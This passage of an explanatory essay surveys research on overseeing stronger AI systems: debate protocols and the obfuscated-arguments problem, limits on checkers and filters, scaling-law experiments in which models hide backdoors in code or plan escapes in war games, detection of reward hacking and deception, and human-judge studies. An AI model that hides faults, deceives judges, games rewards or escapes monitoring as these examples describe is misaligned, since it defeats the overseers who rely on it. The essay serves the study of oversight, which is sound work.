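The theorem also holds when the computation consults a black box, because the last step can be asking a person a question, such as whether one clause of a contract is clear. The second system replaces the polynomials used in Shamir's proof.

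Debate depends on strong assumptions. To play perfectly, the opponent must know which half contains the false count, and this may take as much work as counting the primes. The theorem therefore assumes both systems have unlimited computing power. The judge must also get the last step right. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for real debates on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that the two systems need equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them has to be truthful, which may not be realistic.

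### Flaws that neither system can find

A system with limited computing power may detect that an argument is wrong without locating the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, after encountering it in test debates.

In another factoring example, a dishonest system claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A well-known test quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest system divides the possible factors, all the numbers from 2 up to 10^300, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that this is false but can't tell which range contains one. If the opponent picks a range at random, the dishonest system divides that range into ten more, and so on. After 300 rounds, the opponent's chance of having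 arrived at a factor is less than 1 in 10^299. The opponent could disprove the claim at once by multiplying the factors, but neither system knows them.

In this case, the opponent could explain the quick test to the judge. Many subjects have no such test, and there the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step is right, while the opponent tells her there must be a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is false and she checks twenty at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. A long and entirely correct argument would look much the same to her, and a dishonest opponent could claim that it also contained a mistake.

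Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making the first system write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads the whole argument and picks one step to challenge, and the judge checks only that step. In this *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest system needs only moderate computing power, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so a contract of 10,000 clauses needs no more judgments than a contract of 100.

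People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended this theorem to uncertain judgments. In their example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. It predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw in one study. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

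The theorem requires that small shifts in people's opinions cause only small shifts in the final answer. Even if the probability of the final answer never shifts by more than the raters' probabilities do, the published protocol needs on the order of 10 million judgments to settle one objection. The proof was meant to show that this number does not grow with the length of the argument, and a practical version would have to use a rougher estimate.

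A more basic limitation is that a complete argument that people can check has to exist, and the system has to be able to write it out. For a program, that means explaining how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Systems that learn from huge numbers of examples may also recognize patterns for which they have no step-by-step argument.

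### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Prover–estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, does not require the whole argument. A prover splits a claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. That part becomes the next claim to split. In the last round, a human judges a claim directly.

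Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false part. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a part and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 points if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 points if the part is false, so on average it gains nothing. Hiding a flaw from both systems therefore no longer helps the prover, because the estimator's probabilities only have to reflect its uncertainty.

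An estimator could also try to cheat by giving low odds to a true claim, but it must eventually contradict either its own earlier estimates or the human judge. When it does, an honest prover wins back more than it has lost, because rewards grow each round.

For this to work, the argument must be *stable*. This means that if each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies support. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion almost worthless. Developers also need on the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds to get a useful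 training signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if it is 100.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it less useful but does not help a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems could support mathematical claims with formal proofs, which a simple program can check, and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

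The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover if the prover splits each claim into very few parts. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. Nobody could carry out the procedure it uses to construct that strategy, because each step requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake.

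Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's views of the problem much. A judge could always have protected herself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look just like the dishonest ones. She thinks obfuscation may turn out to be rare in practice, or that a better protocol could check whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one.

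Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar systems, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. So the judge in a debate may be much weaker than the two systems she judges, but those systems must be about equally strong. If the most capable AI has no equal, developers would have to use a second copy of it, and the judge would depend on the two copies not cooperating against her.

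Chen and colleagues try to do without the second system. Earlier researchers had proved that no method with a single prover can work for every computation that queries a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study *robust* computations, where a small share of wrong answers does not change the result. Suppose a contract with 6,000 clauses is acceptable as long as fewer than 5% of them are bad. If 5% or more are bad, a verifier who reads 60 clauses at random has at least a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. But if a single bad clause ruins the contract, she has only a 1% chance of finding it. Some of their methods protect the verifier only against a prover with limited computing power, a restriction that matters more the stronger the prover is.

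Robustness and stability have different definitions, but both exclude conclusions that depend on every detail being right. A conclusion drawn from a poll or a review of many studies may meet both definitions. The claim that 20,000 lines of payroll code contain no deliberately hidden fault meets neither, unless the author also supplies a lot of independent evidence, such as reliable tests of every part of the program.

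### What no overseer can decide

Some limits on checking do not depend on how weak the checker is. According to *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To see why this applies to harm, suppose a checker could correctly label every program "harmful" or "safe". Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program deletes all the user's files if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". Either way, the verdict is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

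The prankster only had to copy the checker, so he did not need to be more intelligent than the company. He could do the same with a better checker. A superintelligence that followed any computable method would face this limit too, even if it were examining programs written by children. Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an overseer is worse off because the system is more intelligent than she is.

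Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program able to run every program a universal Turing machine can, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice. Their argument rules out a general procedure that determines with certainty, for any program and any input, whether harm will follow.

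It does not rule out a checker that is allowed to answer "not proven". Such a checker can fail to find a proof that the prankster's program is safe and refuse to let it run. It will also refuse some harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one.

Developers can also write programs that are easy to check. If part of the payroll program does a fixed list of calculations once for each of the 6,000 employees, anyone can see that this part will finish. If every payment must also pass through a final line that blocks amounts over $20,000, the payroll manager can be sure that the program never pays anyone more than that at once, whatever the other 20,000 lines do. She has to verify that no payment can bypass that line, which is much easier than understanding all the code. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about methods that work for all programs and she needs a proof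 for only one.

(Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could check all their possible states. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 states, so this is no help in practice.)

Most of a modern AI system is a trained neural network, which wasn't designed to make such proofs possible. Developers could put a small verified program around it, like the final line of the payroll program. That works for a limit on payments, but a ban on harmful text is much harder to enforce from outside. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters separate from a language model face serious computational barriers in screening its prompts and answers for harmful content. Such filters may still be worth using to catch some of the harm, but this argument is a reason not to rely on them as a general guarantee.

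Other limits concern how much work a problem takes, unlike undecidability, which no amount of work can overcome. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement and analyzes its complexity, meaning how much work agreement takes.

A guarantee can also cover an average instead of every action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that weaker overseers can keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level if a safe default action is always available and the overseers can observe the losses.

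### What the theorems leave out

A proof covers only what someone has stated precisely. The payroll manager can prove that no payment exceeds $20,000, but she can't prove that the program treats the staff fairly, because she has no formula for fairness.

Debate is supposed to help with such informal claims, but the claims may involve concepts the judge doesn't have. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about advanced mathematics in which both systems agree that "the free functor" is "the left adjoint of a forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard these words can still conclude that the free functor is unique. She is in the same position as the kindergartner who follows rules for logical symbols, except that an opposing debater can warn her about mistakes. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about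 this, and note that people often reason with complex concepts that they have no formal rules for.

The theorems about debate also mostly assume that the human judge answers the final question correctly. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of such questions. If the questions came up at random, the judge would be wrong in one debate out of a hundred. But a dishonest system that knows people's weaknesses could steer every debate toward that 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

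Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. A commenter on prover–estimator debate imagined human judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. The prover could phrase its claims to exploit this, and the estimator would lose points either for contradicting the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and explained that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would examine every branch of the argument. If their bias would make the long process fail, the shortcut can fail for the same reason.

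Even with good judges, a theorem about perfectly played debates does not show that a particular AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To show that this AI is safe, developers would need evidence that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, and that it stays about as honest once it is in use. Most of this evidence has to come from experiments. Developers would also have to use the AI only where some errors are tolerable.

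In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that once we can get the truth out of AI, we can solve the rest of the problem by asking it what the right thing to do is. Suppose a hospital has money left over and asks an AI whether to raise the night nurses' pay or hire another doctor. A debate could establish what each choice would cost and how it would affect waiting times. Two judges who accept these facts may still disagree, because one cares more about the nurses and the other about the patients in the waiting room. If debaters win by convincing the judge, they could defend different answers for different judges.

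## How does the chance of successful oversight change as the gap grows?

The theorems about debate assume good judges and, in most versions, two equally strong debaters. They do not show how often a company's overseers would catch a misbehaving system, or how much worse their chances would be against next year's model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models oversee other language models. They treated oversight as a contest and rated both sides the way chess federations rate players.

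### Ratings and chances

An Elo rating is a score that predicts who will win. If O is the overseer's rating and S is the rating of the system it oversees, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

If the overseer and the system have equal ratings, oversight has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 36% when the system is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. Each further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten, so the chance never reaches zero.

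Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings for each kind of contest, one as overseer and one as overseen system, because a model that is good at spotting lies may not be good at telling them. Each of these *domain ratings* measures how well a model plays one side of one kind of contest. They used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, as its *general rating*, a measure of general intelligence. They could then compare a model's domain ratings with its general rating.

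They expected the curve of domain rating against general rating to have three parts. At the bottom, models are too weak to play, so a little more intelligence doesn't help. For example, a slightly brighter toddler who still can't make legal chess moves will still lose every game. In the middle, each extra point of general rating raises domain rating by roughly the same amount. At the top, the task is *saturated*, meaning the player has found the best possible strategy and more intelligence doesn't improve its results.

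The first test was a children's game in which two players count to 21, taking turns to say the next one to four numbers. Whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. All three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models could not play, ratings rose steadily among the middling models, and they levelled off among the strongest. The strongest models had higher ratings when they moved first than when they moved second.

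Saturation can therefore help or hurt an overseer. If overseeing an AI were like moving first in this game, she could beat a superintelligence after learning five numbers, but if it were like moving second, she would lose to anyone who had learned them. She may also reach her limit before the system reaches its own, and then the system's lead keeps growing for a while.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues then had models play both sides of four games that resemble oversight more closely:

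- In *Mafia*, five villagers, who are the overseers, talk and vote to find the one secret Mafia member, who removes a villager each night.
- In *Debate*, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which answer is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, a model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer decides whether the program is clean.
- In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company plans its escape over several simulated months, a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates and picks the winner.

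The main result is the slope of each side's curve, which measures how fast that side improves with general intelligence. In Mafia and Wargames, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Debate, more intelligent judges did better, but more intelligent debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the overseers had higher ratings throughout, but the models hiding faults improved faster. If both trends continued, those models would eventually overtake the overseers.

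The slope in Backdoor Code may, however, reflect programming skill more than stealth. More intelligent models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but the overseer was about as likely to spot a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one. The slope could therefore flatten once every model can write a working fault.

The chance of successful oversight depends on the slopes as well as the size of the general gap. Suppose an overseer gains one domain point for every general point, and the system gains half a point. The overseer is currently 100 domain points behind, so its chance of success is 36%. If both sides then gain 400 general points, the general gap stays the same, but the overseer gains 400 domain points and the system gains 200. The overseer is now 100 domain points ahead, and its chance is 64%. If the slopes were swapped, the overseer would end up 300 domain points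 behind, and its chance would fall to 15%.

An unaided person can't gain 400 points whenever a new model comes out, so only the system's slope matters for her. If the slope is 1, each advance of 400 general points divides her odds of successful oversight by ten. If it is 0.5, her odds fall to about a third, and if it is 0, as it roughly was for the debaters, they don't change. The favorable slopes in Mafia and Wargames help people only if they can hand the overseer's job to an AI they trust.

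### Passing oversight up a chain

*Nested oversight* is a way of doing that. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. A long climb then consists of several short steps, but every step has to succeed. When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))]^n.

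- A is the general gap between the first overseer and the final system.
- D is the domain gap, which is how far the final system's rating in the game exceeds the first overseer's.

With a general gap of 400 points, the formula gives these chances:

| Steps | Domain gap of 0 | Domain gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

With a domain gap of 0, the final system is 400 points more intelligent than the first overseer but no better at the game. Because the slopes are 1, a system as intelligent as the overseer would be 400 points worse at the game. The game therefore favors overseers. In a chain of two, the first overseer faces a system that is 200 points more intelligent but still 200 points worse at the game, and the overseer succeeds 76% of the time. The second step has the same odds, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. In a chain of three,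 each step succeeds 82% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds slightly less often than the chain of two.

With a domain gap of 400, two equally intelligent models are also equally good at the game. Shorter steps bring each step's chance of success closer to 50% but never above it. Two steps with a 24% chance each have a 6% chance of both succeeding, which is worse than the 9% chance of a single attempt.

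In general, shortening the steps can at best raise the overseer's chance of success at each step to what it would be against a system of equal intelligence. If that chance is 91%, a few extra steps add little risk and can be worthwhile. If it is 50% or less, each extra step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Engels and colleagues likewise conclude from their calculations that a single step is best wherever the system has the advantage at equal intelligence.

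They also found that for a fixed domain gap, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier. For example, with a domain gap of 0 and a general gap of 800, five steps succeed 88% of the time. In this example, 800 points of extra general intelligence leave the system no better at the game than the first overseer, so the game heavily favors overseers. The result doesn't show that more intelligent systems are easier to oversee, because in any one game the two gaps grow together.

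For the four real games, they used the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps in each. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Which side improves faster with intelligence | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate at a given gap, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, and its lead over the other methods is large. But its estimated rate of 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points better than a judge would do by tossing a coin.

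Guessing may also beat the estimated success rates in two of the other games, Mafia and Backdoor Code. Villagers in Mafia who removed a player at random each day would find the Mafia member in more than a third of games. An overseer in Backdoor Code who tossed a coin over each program would reject about half of the faulty ones, though also half of the clean ones, which would be impractical. So Engels and colleagues seem to be wrong that random players almost never win these games, and the estimates of 13.5% and 10.0% probably come from fitted lines extended beyond the range where they apply.

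Even an 88% success rate would be low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 domain points to fail only once in 10,000 attempts. Companies would also have to repeat the process. If every new generation of AI requires its own chain, and each chain works 90% of the time, the chance that all of them work drops below one half by the seventh generation.

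### What the estimates depend on

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so a system 400 points above any of these overseers would be stronger than every model in the study. All four estimates therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side reaches saturation. The researchers also extrapolate when they write in their summary that success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. That claim cannot hold for Debate, where guessing keeps the success rate near 50%.

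Extrapolation is easier to trust if researchers test it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It fits curves to small models, then records a prediction for each larger model before measuring it. Nobody can yet run this test on superintelligence, but researchers could run it on each new generation of models.

Chat ratings are also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. The voters are not rated themselves, so we cannot use the scale to measure how far a human overseer is from any of the models.

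The models were role-playing, because the researchers had instructed them to deceive or escape. One model refused so often that the researchers left it out of Wargames. A system that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it. In Wargames, detailed plans that sound workable do better with the narrator, so success there doesn't show that a model could escape from a real computer.

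The chain calculation treats the steps as independent. If two overseers tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, a chain of two steps at 76% could succeed up to 76% of the time instead of 58%. But errors could also build up if the first overseer approves a model with a small flaw that makes it a worse overseer than its rating suggests. The second step would then succeed less than 76% of the time. The single-step games can't show which effect is more likely.

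The experiments, which ran from February to April 2025, also used models that are now far behind the best. A newer model could be on a different part of the curve, for example past the point where it stops improving as a debate judge.

### Later experiments

No direct replication seems to exist yet. Several later studies test some of the same claims on other tasks, and some suggest that an overseer's performance depends on much more than its general intelligence.

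*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) supports the idea that both slopes matter. It had monitors of three sizes read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in math tasks. Larger monitors caught more cheating, and stronger models were harder to catch. The largest monitor was about five times the size of the middle one but not significantly better, which may be an early sign of saturation. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) also uses separate scores for deceiving and detecting deception, based on a reduced version of Mafia.

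An overseer's general rating would be a fair guide to its performance in games with hidden roles, the type that includes Mafia, but a poor one in simple games where players choose their moves at the same time. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models on many social games. In the hidden-role games, the models rank in the same order as they do across all the games. In the simple simultaneous games, one small model comes second, while a model from the same family with three times as many parameters comes last.

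An overseer can also fail because it doesn't know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a monitoring task where a very simple check would have given the right answer every time. Even when the telltale sign was most obvious, the models averaged only 61%. More capable models did not do detectably better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Once the researchers told them what to compare, the models scored close to 100%.

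Better procedures can make up for some difference in ability. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had AI judges check research work against long lists of requirements. They measured the judges' agreement with human experts on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. A stronger judge that checked the whole list at once scored 0.68. A weaker judge that checked small groups of requirements in separate runs scored 0.75. The stronger judge also scored 0.75 when it was given as much computing power as all the weaker judge's runs combined. Splitting the list made little difference when each item was easy to check.

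The payroll manager could use the same method by having one reviewer check only the overtime rules, another only sick leave, and so on. In the Elo model, a good procedure raises the overseer's domain rating without changing its general rating. The rating gap between two models therefore depends partly on how people organize the work.

In the four games, the overseer wins by detecting or containing the system, but detection helps little if the overseer then makes a bad decision. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged negotiations over a used car. The seller asked $12,600 and knew that the transmission was failing, which would cost about $6,000 to repair. A third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. Buyers walked away more often after these warnings, but less capable buyers often could not use them to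 make a fair counteroffer, and some still accepted a bad deal.

In one set of experiments, larger systems were easier to oversee. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity during training and flags answers that look deceptive. Trusted reviewers then judged the flagged answers. At the detector's most sensitive setting, the share of answers that were deceptive and went undetected fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The internal patterns for honest and deceptive answers were easier to tell apart in larger models.

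The detector gives the overseer information that a player in Mafia never has, so the overseer does not have to outwit the system. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on one kind of deception and used it on another, it flagged between 43% and 67% of one model family's honest answers in some tests. At that rate, the trusted reviewers would have to check so many answers that the detector would save them little work. The lies were also easy to spot from the text alone, so the experiments do not show that the detector would catch lies that a reader would miss.

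### A gradual decline or a sudden break?

Engels and colleagues report that, within the range they tested, success changed gradually with the gap, and a given gap had different effects in different games. They found no sudden collapse, which we would expect if oversight became meaningless at some fixed gap. This counts against the idea that any overseer who is less intelligent than the system must fail. It also gives pessimists some support, because oversight can fail without a sudden break or a difference in kind. If an overseer's odds keep falling by a factor of ten, they soon become too small to rely on.

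The method also makes gradual decline look more natural than it may be. The Elo formula gives the weaker side a chance above zero at any finite rating gap, just as measuring intelligence in real numbers guarantees a finite gap between any two minds. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines, with or without a flat part at either end. A collapse within the tested range would probably have put points far below the line, but these lines cannot predict a collapse outside that range.

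If, beyond some gap, systems started to hide faults that an overseer lacked the concepts to recognize, the overseer's success rate would drop to the level of guessing and stay there, however much time it had. This would be hard to notice in Debate, because a judge who understood nothing would still be right 50% of the time. It would take roughly 3,500 debates to distinguish that judge with reasonable confidence from one who is right 51.7% of the time.

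Researchers could look for such a break now by having models from early 2025 oversee much newer ones, which would create gaps far larger than 274 points. They would have to choose overseers that can play the game well against opponents of equal ability, since a model that can't play at all would fail at any gap.

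## Can weaker judges supervise stronger models in experiments?

Engels and colleagues rated overseers by having models play against one another. Other researchers have tested particular ways of helping a weak judge, often with people as the judges. They can check whether a judge was right only if someone knows the correct answer, and in the cases that matter most nobody will. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the results at the end.

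A judge can have less information, less skill or less general intelligence than the system it supervises. A juror has less information than a witness who saw the accident, but a video would quickly close that gap. A juror who has to assess an engineer's calculations may lack the skill, which would take years to acquire. A six-year-old juror would be behind in general intelligence, whatever the case was about. Most experiments so far have hidden a text from the judge, so they mainly test a gap in information.

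### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's design in 2022. The system was a chat assistant that often made mistakes, and the overseers were people hired through a data-labeling company. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialized knowledge. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The gap was therefore in knowledge for the first group and in reading time for the second. Every question had four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

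| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The teams did better than either the people or the assistant alone. People working on the stories asked the assistant for quotations and looked for them in the text. People working on the exam questions often presented each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

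The help also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote of four people reached the highest certainty the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. The payroll manager could not rely on a method that is wrong about one time in five when it seems certain.

The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best person from each of the two groups of five, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and had no gap to bridge. Excluding them fits the design but leaves only eight people.

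*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly than those who didn't. Perhaps participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them, catching few of its mistakes.

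Suppose a woman knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. She scores 55% alone. If she instead takes the assistant's answer whenever she doesn't know, and it is right about 60% of those questions, she scores 76%. These figures are close to the real ones, although she has not checked a single answer. Her contribution would disappear if the assistant already knew everything she knows. (The reanalysis doesn't prove that this is what happened, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions.)

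Recchia and colleagues then designed a test in which prior knowledge would help much less. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for three of the four questions.

The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers, so by this measure their supervision made the results slightly worse than no supervision.

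An overseer is most useful when the model is wrong, which happened once per participant. In 72 of these 192 cases, the participant still gave the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But participants also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had right, which more than canceled out the gain.

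Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. They caught more of the model's mistakes, though their stated probabilities were less accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched online to check a model's long answers became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

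A person can work hard at overseeing an AI, and feel more confident as a result, without overseeing it any better. In experiments that only compare people with and without an AI's help, people may score higher with help simply because they copied a better source. To find out whether people oversee an AI well, researchers also have to compare the human-AI team with the AI alone and count how many of the AI's mistakes the team catches.

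### Debates about a hidden text

The debate in that study consisted of only two arguments. In a longer debate, each side can answer the other. Researchers have tested this mainly with stories that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly students from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could show the judge short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine quotations.

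The same people served as judges and debaters, so the judges were about as intelligent and skilled as the debaters and differed only in how much information they had. Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes. On average, the judges saw only 3.5% of the story, so they did not succeed by reading most of it in quotations.

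When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, to write 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive one. They tested both humans and language models as judges.

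| Judge | Experts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Without any help, the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 60% of the time and the model judges 48%, which is no better than guessing. People who had read the stories would have scored at least about 89%. For human judges, then, hearing two opposing experts was nearly as good as reading the text. A model judge that had read the text scored 92.5%, so debate closed less of the gap between judging without help and judging with the text for models.

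As the experts became more persuasive, model judges became less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. Accuracy probably fell in consultancies because the models already argued well for right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. It rose in debates because the debater with the right answer gained more from better arguments than its opponent did. The pattern was similar in the human experiments, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people lowered accuracy in consultancies from 80% to 74% and raised it in debates from 78% to 84%, although neither change was statistically significant.

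A persuasive system is therefore most dangerous when the overseer hears only from it. Suppose the payroll system tells the manager that a new tax rule requires a strange deduction. If the system is persuasive, she may never look for the exception to the rule. An equally persuasive opponent would have a strong incentive to show her the exception.

Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which judges chose wrongly. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after changing which answer they favored. In 46%, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters and stricter rules might prevent both problems. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never got the crucial evidence out of a dishonest expert. This happened in 52% of the errors, and a more capable expert would probably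 hide the evidence better.

Human judges in debates also had some sense of when they were likely to be right. In one version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody else. But in the debates between humans run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

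These judges had no prior opinions about the stories, but real overseers often have opinions about what they judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, though it helped people with mainstream views more. When those people stayed wrong, consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

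The reliance on verified quotations is a more serious limitation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Their results apply to disputes that a quotation, a document or a measurement can help settle. The payroll manager has such evidence for a question about one employee's contract. But if a fault is spread over several parts of the code, a debater could quote every relevant line accurately and she might still not understand what the lines do together.

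### When nothing is hidden from the judge

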